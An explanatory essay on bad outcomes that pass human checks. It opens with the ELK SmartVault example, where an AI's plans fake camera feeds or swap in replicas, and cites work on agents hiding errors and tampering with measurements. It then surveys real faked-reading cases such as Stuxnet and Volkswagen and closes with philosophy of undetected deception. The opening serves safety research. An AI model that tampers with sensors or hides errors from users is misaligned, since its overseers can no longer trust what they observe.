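# Bad outcomes that look good to every human check

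## The stolen diamond and the faked camera feed

A bad outcome can look like a good one to everybody who checks. A standard example in AI safety research is a vault whose camera keeps showing a diamond after somebody has stolen it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed the example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend. Nobody has built such a vault, and its inventors call it a simplified caricature. The example is appealing because it leaves little to dispute, since the diamond is either in the room or not and the owner wants it there.

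The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators, which are the doors, locks, traps and other parts that can do something to a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is the predictor, a model that has learned to forecast what the camera will show. It takes the video so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and outputs the video to expect if the vault carries them out. People judge how good predicted videos look, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor, and the vault performs the one whose predicted video the second model scores highest.

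People can judge a plan this way without understanding it. They can follow some of the action sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, and they can judge those only by the predicted video. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, the AI practises against simulated thieves until it starts adding traps that no human designed. A thief walks up to the diamond and seems to vanish. The people in charge don't know how, but they can see the diamond on the screen, so they give the plan a good mark.

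Some plans get a good rating even though the diamond is stolen. The complicated sequence of actions may have ended with a fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that no longer shows the room. In the Astral Codex Ten version, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and walks out with the real one. The people watching see a diamond, just as they would if the vault had stopped the thief.

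### One picture, several outcomes

An *outcome*, or state, is how things really are, including the parts nobody sees. An *observation* is what a person or sensor receives from an outcome. A *check* is any procedure people use to try to find out which outcome they are in, such as watching the video, scratching the stone or sending somebody to look. Christiano and colleagues count a human inspector as one more sensor, so the inspector's report is also an observation. They worry most about a case in which the vault's AI incapacitates the inspector and sends the owner a reassuring report in the inspector's place.

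*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) relates outcomes to observations with a function O, which maps each state s to the observation O(s) it produces. (For a noisy sensor, the paper uses the probability of each observation given the state, but the vault example doesn't require this.) Consider four outcomes, and suppose the owner has a camera and might also add a scratch test, which only something as hard as a diamond can pass.

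| Outcome | Is the diamond there? | Camera picture | Scratch test |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: nobody has touched anything | Yes | Diamond | Pass |
| s₂: a glass replica stands on the pedestal | No | Diamond | Fail |
| s₃: the pedestal is empty, with a photograph over the lens | No | Diamond | Fail |
| s₄: the pedestal is empty and the camera works | No | Empty pedestal | Fail |

If O stands for the camera alone, then O(s₁) = O(s₂) = O(s₃), and only O(s₄) differs. O therefore can't be inverted, and a picture of a diamond shows only that the outcome is s₁, s₂ or s₃. If a person scores outcomes by applying a rule f to the picture, the score is f(O(s)), so s₁ and s₂ get the same score whatever the rule. Looking harder at the picture doesn't help, because if a sharp-eyed viewer can spot a strip of tape at the edge of the frame, then s₁ and s₃ produce different observations.

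People's prior expectations also affect what they conclude from the picture. Lang and colleagues write B(s | o) for the probability that a person gives to state s after seeing observation o. Suppose the owner starts out 97 per cent sure of s₁ and gives each of the other three states 1 per cent. The picture of the diamond rules out s₄ and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so the owner's confidence in s₁ rises to 97/99, or about 98 per cent. It rises by the same amount if the diamond has been stolen and the camera feed faked, because the owner sees the same picture.

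With the scratch test added, each observation is a pair of results, and no other row has the same pair as s₁. So it makes no sense to call two outcomes *indistinguishable* without saying by which checks. The camera alone can't distinguish the untouched vault from the glass replica, but the camera and scratch test together can. More checks can always be added, so indistinguishability comes in degrees.

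ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report ("ELK" abbreviates its title), mentions tampered cameras and a fake diamond among the ways the diamond could merely appear safe. A thief who knows about the scratch test can bring a harder fake. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) models the vault in a few lines of code as a list of items, with three measurements to check it. These are the greatest shine of any item, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one run, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, the robber removes the glass, and the diamond stays where it was. All three measurements come out positive. In another run, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, and the protector has rewritten the vault's own functions so that the other two measurements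 also come out positive. The three readings are the same as in the first run, even though the diamond is gone.

The same problem can arise without a vault. Lang and colleagues describe an AI assistant that installs software and can send its error messages to a place where the user never sees them. If the user sees no error, the assistant may have left the system untouched, or it may have tried an installation that failed and hidden the error. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the observation function to AI agents that use software tools to work through long tasks. In that paper, s is the whole record of the agent's actions and their results, and O(s) is the part that the evaluator looks at, which is mainly the final result.

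### Detecting, stating and understanding a difference

Writers can mean importantly different things when they say that people "cannot draw the distinction" between two outcomes.

It may mean that people cannot *detect* the difference, because every check available to them gives the same result in the good outcome and the bad one. The table illustrates this meaning. Whether people can detect the difference depends on their instruments and access, so a new instrument can quickly change the answer.

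It may mean that people lack the concepts to *state* the difference. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes the flu, and an AI whose model of the world contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, these people can detect that something is wrong, but they cannot say that a virus passed from one guest to the next, because they have no concept of a virus. Now suppose instead that someone poisoned the guests. These people understand the sentence "Somebody poisoned them", but they might still blame the miasma, and so fail to detect a difference that they are able to state.

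People may also be unable to understand how the bad outcome came about. Suppose the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors, based on physical principles that no human knows, to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous. The corruption makes the camera show a diamond that is gone. An engineer could read the full list of the vault's actions and find nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues note that, in their examples generally, a human may be unable to follow the events that led to the theft but can still easily understand that the diamond is not in the room.

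People could describe the vault theft but not detect it. The thief's method may be one that nobody understands, or it may be as simple as taping a photograph over the camera lens. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" deliberately considers only differences that people can describe. Its central examples of undetectable robbery include swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the real one. It excludes cases such as replacing the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, because it is unclear what would then count as the diamond being gone.

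They make the same distinction in an example about people instead of a diamond. A camera appears to show humans leading ordinary, contented lives. But the video data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, human-shaped automata, or actors trained to look happy. The original humans might also be there, but with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Anybody can understand each of these possibilities, but the video would not reveal any of them.

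The tiny machines also provide an example near the limit of what people can explain. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he answers "7" because a machine nudged one of his neurons. People have no explanation for that answer beyond chance, so Christiano and colleagues accept an AI attributing it to chance. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in Bob's hollowed-out brain produces "Paris", the usual explanation, that Bob knows the capital and is telling her, is now false.

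### Models, concepts and human feedback

For an owner watching a screen, the presence of the diamond is a *latent variable*, meaning a quantity in someone's model of the world that they infer rather than directly observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define what is latent relative to a particular agent making a particular decision. Whatever the agent has immediate access to when deciding is observable, and everything else is latent. A program that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine can guess the sunshine, because it affects the other readings. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle in September 1846, when he found it through a telescope about one degree from the calculated position.

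Two parties with the same observations can infer different things from them. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that navigates by laser scans and sends every scan to its human operator. The scans are a meaningless cloud of points to the operator, but the drone's AI can use them to judge the shape and distance of the objects around it. Similarly, the SmartVault's owner may well have the same video and list of actions as the predictor and still infer much less from them. In the simple model of the predictor that Christiano and colleagues use, when the predictor correctly forecasts that tampering will make the camera show a diamond, its calculation has to reflect the tampering somewhere. They therefore hope to train an added part, which they call a reporter, to answer people's questions about what is going on.

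The predictor may not calculate in human concepts, though. An *ontology* is the set of basic concepts in which a person or a machine describes the world. The owner's ontology might contain a single item for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might contain an entry for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this case, because one can find the points the diamond occupies and see which of the owner's descriptions they fall under. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when two ontologies do not translate cleanly into each other. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognise the machine's working parts as concepts at all.

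Developers also use human judgement to train real AI systems, mainly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has been used for ChatGPT, Claude and many other models. In a simple form, a person compares two samples of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A learning algorithm estimates from many such choices what the person is rewarding, and further training pushes the AI towards behaviour that scores well by that estimate. Lang and colleagues point out that earlier theory assumed the person sees the whole state s. In their model, the person sees only the observation o and chooses according to the belief B(s | o), like the owner at the screen.

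The example raises a question about values and a question about incentives, which need different kinds of answer. The owner wants a diamond and would not be content with a picture of one, even when no check in use can tell an untouched vault from a robbed one. Do people's values depend on differences they cannot detect, and might they also depend on differences people cannot state or understand? The AI chooses its plans by f(O(s)), a score that is equally high for the diamond and for a good enough fake. What will a system do if people reward it only for what they observe, and how far can they correct it by adding sensors, asking it questions or inspecting its internals?

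## Faked readings that passed every check in use

Outside thought experiments like the SmartVault, people have often faked readings to deceive one another, and court records and official findings document some of these cases. Normally, a sensor samples the thing being measured, such as the air in a city, a channel such as a cable carries the signal, and a person or a computer records the result. Someone can fake the reading at any of these points, including at the thing being measured. The reading can also be misleading if the thing under test behaves better only while the test is running.

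| Case | What people cared about | What the check measured | Where the fake entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi, 2025–26 (alleged) | Air that is safe to breathe across the city | Pollution at 39 monitoring stations | The air around a station |
| Xi'an, 2016 | Air that is safe to breathe across the city | Particles in the air that a sampler draws in | The sensor |
| Natanz, about 2007–10 | Centrifuges that run without damage | Pressure readings on control-room screens | The channel |
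| Tianshui, 2024–25 | Children's health | Lead in blood samples | The record |
| Hamaoka, until 2025 | Reactors that would survive an earthquake | The operator's estimate of the worst shaking | The record |
| Volkswagen, 2009–15 | Clean exhaust on the road | Exhaust during a laboratory test | Behaviour during the test |

The Delhi case is still disputed, and no court or official inquiry has found anyone at fault. The evidence for the other cases comes from judgments, official investigations, admissions or, for Natanz, the attackers' own code.

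### Water around the monitors in Delhi

In October 2025 a reporter for the Indian news site Newslaundry found city tankers spraying water around an air monitoring station in Jahangirpuri, one of Delhi's most polluted districts. Pritam (2025), in *Delhi AQI ‘fraud’*, quotes a driver who sprayed near the monitor twice a day and said three or four more tankers came daily. Dasgupta (2025), in *India’s capital accused of tampering with air quality readings*, describes a truck circling the same campus three weeks later and aiming water towards the equipment. Its crew sprayed the campus for ten minutes on each of four daily rounds.

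Sunil Dahiya, an analyst at a Delhi think-tank, told Dasgupta that the water lowers the readings in two ways. It washes particles out of the air around the equipment, and the extra moisture makes the remaining particles clump into heavier ones that settle. If he is right, the monitor may have been working correctly. The air on the wet campus would have been a little cleaner, and the students Dasgupta saw playing badminton there were breathing it. The reading is misleading only if someone takes it to describe the rest of the district, where Pritam found mounds of dust and a stallholder who had to wipe the counter every five minutes.

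Dahiya expected only a slight effect on the city's average. On the day of Dasgupta's visit, the station still recorded 180 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, more than ten times the World Health Organization's daily limit, so the air still registered as heavily polluted. But even a small effect can matter. The city government announced the cleanest first half of November in three years based on an average air quality index of 348, compared with 367 the year before. Delhi also imposes restrictions, up to a halt on construction, when the index passes set levels.

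Critics also accuse the government of switching stations off when the air is worst. During the night after Diwali in 2025, when fireworks add to the smog, only 19 of the 39 stations were working at 1 a.m. and only 12 at 3 a.m. The city lost 163 hours of readings from the festival's peak, compared with 34 in 2024. Losing readings from the worst hours lowered the average.

Officials have dismissed the accusations as politically motivated and argue that water is sprinkled all over the city. The opposition Aam Aadmi Party renewed the charge about water in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AAP alleges AQI data manipulation in Delhi* (2026). Days later, Hindustan Times' *‘Delhi AQI crossed 3,000’* (2026) described reports that many stations had again stopped reporting on Diwali night.

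### Cotton in the samplers in Xi'an

Officials in Xi'an, in northwestern China, tampered with the air samplers themselves. Li Sen headed air monitoring in the city's Chang'an district. When a national monitoring station there moved to a university roof on 4 February 2016, Li got the key and memorised the password. From the next day until 6 March, he and three subordinates went in and stuffed cotton into the samplers 28 times, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). Li told the court that the head of the district's environmental bureau had ordered them to do "whatever it takes" to lower the readings.

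According to a judgment summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the Chang'an station's reading for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) fell from 361 to 213 between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March. Over the same period, the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. If the Chang'an reading had risen in the same proportion, it would have reached about 412, nearly twice the published figure. The next afternoon it rose from 188 to 426 within an hour while readings at the neighbouring stations barely changed, presumably because someone had removed the cotton.

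The station sent its readings to a national centre every hour for live publication, and the environment ministry used them in a ranking of 74 cities. The deception lasted about a month. Auditors at the national centre noticed that the figures were unusually low, and police arrested five people, who received prison terms of 15 to 22 months. Two officials in Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, also went to prison for stuffing samplers with cotton. One of them had first carried the samplers out of view of the security cameras.

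### Twenty-one seconds of normal readings at Natanz

At Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, attackers used a malicious program called Stuxnet to replace the sensor readings sent to the control room. Stuxnet infected the industrial computers that controlled the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the program's code. Stuxnet recorded the sensor signals for 21 seconds and then replayed the recording in a loop. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out, which raised the pressure. The operators' screens kept showing normal operation. Any alarm software received the same recording, so an automatic check would have done no better than the operators.

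Relief valves might still have spoiled the attack, because separate pressure controllers opened them whenever the pressure got too high. As far as Langner could tell, the attackers dealt with this by faking readings at the pressure sensors as well as in the channel, changing the sensors' calibration so that the controllers treated any pressure as normal.

Langner found that Stuxnet did not replay recordings while it changed the speed of the centrifuges, although popular accounts often say it did. The speed attack came later and was much cruder. It ran the rotors at 84,600 revolutions per minute instead of 63,000 for 15 minutes, and about a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. During these attacks the program suspended the normal control code, so a screen that took its figures from the infected computer would have kept showing the last speed from before the attack.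 Staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

The plant's centrifuges were an old design that often broke anyway, which helped the attackers. Langner argues that they chose not to wreck hundreds of machines at once because Iranian engineers would have found the cause easily. It seems they wanted the machines to wear out early and the engineers to doubt their own competence.

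The extent of the damage is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported that a major problem hit at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by two years, but warns that the problems visible in inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had another cause. The earliest known version of Stuxnet existed by 2007, and an antivirus company in Belarus came across a later one in 2010.

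### Blood tests and an earthquake estimate

Hospital staff in Tianshui, also in northwestern China, changed results that the laboratory had already produced. Cooks at a private kindergarten had been colouring the children's food with industrial pigments, one of which was about a fifth lead by weight. According to Caixin's *Dozens of Officials Probed in Kindergarten Lead-Poisoning Scandal* (2025), the director and an investor wanted the food to look more appealing to parents. The colouring made harmful food look better to people judging it by eye, but it may not have been meant to deceive them about safety, since it isn't clear that the director and investor knew about the lead, and the director regularly ate the food too.

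The hospital's role is much less in doubt. Sixth Tone's *Gansu Kindergarten Poisoning* (2025), citing the official investigation, reports that staff lowered one child's blood-lead result from 440.14 micrograms per litre to 103, and another's from 292.37 to 42.37. Ma and Liu (2025) reported in *Gansu hospital under external management after falsifying lead test results* that the hospital admitted tampering and that the province put outside managers in charge of it. Seven children from the kindergarten had abnormal results there between May 2024 and June 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Abnormal blood lead levels in children detected in hospital* (2025), a newswire summary of the official findings, but the hospital did not raise the alarm.

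Some parents took their children to hospitals in Xi'an, in the neighbouring province. McCarthy reports in *Local government investigation into kindergarten lead poisoning in China reveals deep distrust* that a local department had told one mother her child's lead level was normal. A Xi'an hospital measured it at 528 micrograms per litre, which Chinese guidelines class as severe poisoning. Investigators eventually found raised levels in 247 children and 28 staff, and police arrested six people from the kindergarten. Nobody has estimated how much harm an honest result would have prevented.

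The provincial disease control agency also produced misleading results when it tested 267 samples in July 2025. Sixth Tone attributes this to samples being left standing for over two hours without proper shaking, while Dang reports in *China lead poisoning* that the agency falsified results as well. A parent who saw a low result could not have told whether carelessness or fraud had caused it.

A record can also be false because nobody did the calculation it describes. Chubu Electric Power wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a part of the Japanese coast known to be at risk of very large earthquakes. The nuclear regulator can't observe a future earthquake, so it examined the company's estimate of the strongest shaking the plant could experience. TerraDaily reported that the regulator approved an estimate of 1,200 gal (somewhat more than the acceleration of a falling object) in September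 2023. But the company had used a different method from the one it described to the regulator, and Republic World (2026) reported that the company had for years supplied fabricated data that understated the danger.

A whistleblower told the regulator in February 2025, and the company admitted the fabrication that December. The regulator halted the restart review and ordered the company to give a detailed account, according to The Star's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* (2026). Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that regulatory officials later concluded the fraud had continued after their investigation began. The company had also overwritten data, and the regulator's chairman said he suspected a cover-up, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*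 (2026). By then, the fraud's main consequence was the halted restart review. If the reactors had restarted, an earthquake might have provided the next direct evidence about the estimate.

### Cars that were clean only during the test

American regulators wanted cars on the road to emit low levels of nitrogen oxides, which harm health. They tested the cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed procedure. Volkswagen wrote software that detected when this procedure was under way. It monitored inputs such as barometric pressure, which "precisely track the parameters" of the official test, according to the government's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and cut them back in normal driving.

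The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, those with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times. The laboratory readings were accurate, and nobody had tampered with the instruments or results, but the same cars emitted more on the road than they did in the test.

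The fraud came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure three European diesels under real-world conditions, and the road results did not match the laboratory ones. Volkswagen denied having any such software until September 2015. It later agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, a total of $4.3 billion according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, on top of multi-billion-dollar settlements over the cars. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* calls the fraud a "decade-long scheme".

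### Every check in use, or every check

Each of these fakes passed a particular check, usually the one an official decision depended on, rather than every human check. In several cases, someone could have exposed them with existing equipment.

The Xi'an case hardly qualifies as passing every check in use. A PM10 reading of 213 from one station could come from moderately polluted air or from much dirtier air filtered through a wad of cotton. But the neighbouring stations reported 361, and that difference is much harder to explain innocently. The national centre already had both numbers, so anyone there could compare them, and the fake was discovered once somebody did.

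Volkswagen's cars would have kept passing the laboratory test however often regulators repeated it, so somebody had to measure them outside the laboratory. More measurement might not have helped much at Hamaoka, because the fraud was in how the company had obtained its number, and exposing it took someone who knew. Malware researchers discovered Stuxnet without any check on the centrifuges.

Investigators can usually recover a true reading if the fake was introduced late in the process, but if it was introduced at the start, somebody has to measure again. At Tianshui the laboratory had measured the children's blood correctly before anyone changed the results, so investigators could compare the original data with the hospital's information system. There was no such original in Xi'an, where the samplers never took in a normal flow of air, or in the Volkswagen case, where nobody had taken an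 honest reading. Natanz is a partial exception. The true signals still reached the infected computer, and the attack code monitored the state of the centrifuges so that it could stop before the damage became obvious.

The faked readings did not deceive everyone. In an October 2025 survey that Dasgupta cites, 87 per cent of people in and around Delhi had little or no trust in the government's air quality data. They could see the smog, and some carried hand-held monitors. But the city's restrictions follow the official index, so anyone hoping to avoid them needs only to lower the official readings. Engineers at Natanz also knew that centrifuges were breaking, but the replayed readings hid the reason from them.

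People who fake readings also respond when the set of checks changes. In Xi'an, two of Li's subordinates went back to the station to delete surveillance footage. Volkswagen employees deleted files after the company had confessed. A truck driver near another Delhi monitor, at Anand Vihar, told a Newslaundry reporter that drivers had been under orders to keep away since a video of the spraying went viral. Regulators adapt too. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software. A claim that a fake "passes every check" therefore needs to specify which checks were in use and when.

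### Fakes that nobody has found

Every proven case here is one that somebody exposed, so unexposed fakes are missing, however common they may be. This is a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because the way cases enter a sample depends on the thing being studied.

Exposed fakes can be a strongly biased sample of all fakes. Suppose there are 100 fakes, half clumsy and half careful, and investigators expose 80 per cent of the clumsy ones but only 10 per cent of the careful ones. The known cases would then be 40 clumsy fakes and 5 careful ones. Someone who studied only those 45 would conclude that almost nine in ten fakes are clumsy. They might also conclude that fakes are usually exposed eventually, although 55 of the 100 never were.

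The durations of the exposed fakes are biased in the same way. The cotton in Xi'an lasted a month and Volkswagen's software several years, but an average over exposed cases would leave out any fake that began in the same year as either of them and is still working.

In most of these cases, the faking was exposed through a channel that the fakers had not planned for, such as a neighbouring station, a road test or a hospital in another city. This is close to being true by definition, because a faker who had successfully planned for the channel would not have been exposed by it. The cases therefore show that fakers can overlook things, but we can't use them to estimate how often fakers overlook nothing.

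Stuxnet is a rare example of faked readings that nearly stayed hidden. In 2007 somebody submitted a sample of the early version, which replayed sensor readings, to VirusTotal, a shared service for identifying malicious software, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The later version was far more conspicuous because it spread itself between computers and used several previously unknown weaknesses in Windows. It still contained the old replay code but no longer ran it. Langner thinks that without the later version, the early one might never have been discovered.

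Other evidence also suggests that some faked readings may go undetected. The Tianshui investigators said that the hospital's laboratory had manipulated blood tests before, but gave no details. The regulator had already approved the Hamaoka estimate when the whistleblower came forward. Without the whistleblower, the estimate might have stood for as long as no severe earthquake struck.

Lists of suspected fakes can also include false accusations. The Delhi government, for example, may yet show that it was not targeting the monitors with its sprinklers. Counting only proven cases avoids that mistake but leaves out more of the successful fakes.

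Random inspections would give a fairer sample, because they don't depend on someone first noticing something odd. An agency could pick cars at random and measure them on the road, or send a random share of blood samples to a second laboratory. But inspectors would still find only the fakes that their own test can reveal. A fake that passes every check people could ever carry out would go undetected in a random inspection and never appear in a list of scandals, so we can't tell from the historical record whether any exist.

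## Whether a deception nobody discovers is bad

If a fake passes every check that anyone will ever carry out, nobody has the unpleasant experience of finding out. Philosophers disagree about whether anything bad has happened to the person it fooled, though they usually discuss false friends and unfaithful spouses rather than stolen diamonds. They disagree because they hold different theories of *well-being*, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Kagan (1992), in *The limits of well-being*, sorts these theories by what they count toward well-being. Some count only pleasure and pain, some add other mental states, and some also add facts outside the mind, which might include whether a man's friends actually like him.

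### The machine, the betrayed man and the businessman

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years the user comes out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences, but while inside has no idea that the tank exists. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them. Nozick thought that we would not use such a machine, and drew a conclusion from this:

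1. If only experience mattered, people would have no reason to refuse the machine.
2. Most people would refuse it, even leaving aside their duties to others.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience is worth having.
4. So experience is not all that makes a life go well.

Nozick suggested what might matter to people besides their experiences. People want to do certain things, not only to feel as if they are doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether somebody who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. They may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

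The third premise is the easiest to attack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that what most people value needn't be valuable. For example, most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't making a mistake. So the argument works only as an inference to the best explanation, and it fails if something else explains the refusals better.

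In 1989 Nozick added a case with no tank. Parents would not want their child to have a happy life that depended on deceptions the child never detected. In this life, critics only pretend to admire the child's art, the child's partner is secretly unfaithful, and the child's own children seem loving but aren't. The person enjoys what he takes to be admiration and love, but "he wants them to be so". This case is much closer to the faked camera feed than the tank is, because the person lives in the real world and only the signals about it are false.

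Nagel (1970), in *Death*, had already discussed a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. People often say that what you don't know can't hurt you, and on that view the man has suffered no misfortune. Nagel thought this got the explanation backwards:

1. People suffer when they discover a betrayal, and it is reasonable that they do.
2. Their suffering is reasonable only if the betrayal was already bad.
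3. So betrayal is bad apart from the pain of discovering it, and is still bad if nobody ever does.

Nagel called this the natural view and did not claim to have proved it. To show that a person can suffer a misfortune without minding it, he described an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him in the condition of a contented infant. The patient has everything he now wants, but most people would think something terrible had happened to him.

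Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman makes the comparison more directly. One businessman lives happily because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. Another has exactly the same experiences, but everybody around him is pretending, for personal gain. In the version that Weijers (2017) presents, both men have already died, so neither can still find anything out. The argument is short:

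1. The two lives felt the same from the inside.
2. The deceived man's life went worse.
3. So how well a life goes depends on more than how it feels.

### If only experience counts

*Hedonism* about well-being is the view that pleasure and pain alone determine how good a life is for the person living it. It is one of the mental state theories, which hold that whatever doesn't affect your consciousness can't be good or bad for you. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of these theories accept that an outside event such as winning a Nobel Prize can improve the winner's life, but only through what it leads the winner to feel. They have to say that the two businessmen had equally good lives, and explain why most people think otherwise.

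Fear of discovery may be part of the explanation. Readers who are told that the businessman never finds out may still imagine that he does, since a whole family and office would find it hard to keep such a secret. People do have trouble accepting the terms of such stories. In a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 34 per cent of those who refused the experience machine gave reasons that contradicted its description, such as a worry that it would break down. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Löhr (2018) tested philosophers in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 46 per cent of those who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople.

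True beliefs are also usually useful because they help people avoid disappointment, so even somebody who cared only about pleasure would benefit from strongly disliking being fooled. That dislike might persist in an imaginary case where the truth is useless. Matthew Silverstein similarly argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to live in reality. According to the encyclopedia, this argument assumes that people are motivated only by pleasure, which their refusal of the machine seems to contradict. A desire can also continue after its original cause stops mattering. A child may learn to love the piano because her parents praise her for practising, but as an adult she may want to play without caring about the praise.

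Another problem with the businessman case is that the people deceiving him are behaving badly. Readers may be reacting to that, or to the thought that a genuine life contributes more to the world, as Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued. The wording of the question also matters. Kneer and Haybron (2024) found in *The folk concept of the good life* that most people are much less willing to say that someone with a bad character has a "good life", but no less willing to say that such a person is happy or doing well. A reader who calls the deceived man's life "worse" may therefore not mean that it was worse for him.

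### What people choose in surveys

Hedonists can also explain the refusals by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, since plugging in means giving up the life one already has. To test this, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that their whole lives so far had been a simulation and to say whether they wanted to unplug. One group learned nothing about their real lives. A second group learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. About 24 students answered each version.

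Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year students one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's original. In another, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. Students had to say which life would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring everyone else. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, put the same choice to 81 people recruited online but made Boris equally happy either way. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared a short version of the machine with a pill. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, surveyed 140 Americans about one machine and 101 about another.

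| Survey | The choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Unplug, with no details of real life | 54% |
| De Brigard | Unplug and be in prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Unplug and be rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's original machine | 84% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Boris, happier in the machine | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in both | 90% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A short version of the machine | 71% |
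| Weijers, 2018 | A permanent place in a machine | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, when family and friends have all entered their own machines | 32% |

The Monaco result is the most surprising. Leaving the machine offered both reality and riches, yet half the students stayed, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. De Brigard concluded that people dislike abandoning the life they have known, whether real or virtual. When he told another group that life outside was nothing like the life they had experienced, 59 per cent stayed. But with 24 students in a group, the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single person, and each figure could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Only the prison result clearly differs from the others. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends the status quo explanation and adds that people may be avoiding risk.

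This attachment is also not obviously a bias. Students who unplugged would have lost everybody they knew. The philosopher Basil Smith ran similar surveys on a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay plugged in when unplugging meant starting life anew. According to *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019), Smith thinks it rational to hold on to people and places one values. *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* (Nebel, 2015) likewise argues that it can be fully rational to prefer valuable things that already exist.

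Weijers reached the Boris case in stages. Removing distractions from Nozick's story raised the share choosing the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added another 12. Weijers concluded that the final version gives no strong evidence for or against mental state theories. That seems right as far as the majority goes, but about 45 per cent still thought Boris should give up a much more enjoyable life for a real one, even though he would never know the difference.

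Rowland argues that many of the others may value reality too, but value pleasure more. With pleasure equal, 73 of the 81 chose reality for Boris. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because choosing reality meant giving up no pleasure. Suppose both lives contain pleasure *e*, and you think there is a probability *p* that reality adds further value *v*. Then the machine life is worth *e* and the real life is worth *e* + *pv* on average, which is more as long as *p* is above zero. Somebody who was 99 per cent sure of hedonism should still choose reality. When the machine offers extra pleasure *d*, as it did in Weijers's version, the real life is worth more only if *pv* is greater than *d*. So Weijers's 45 per cent is better evidence of how much people care about reality than Rowland's 90 per cent.

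The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most wrote that reality mattered in itself.

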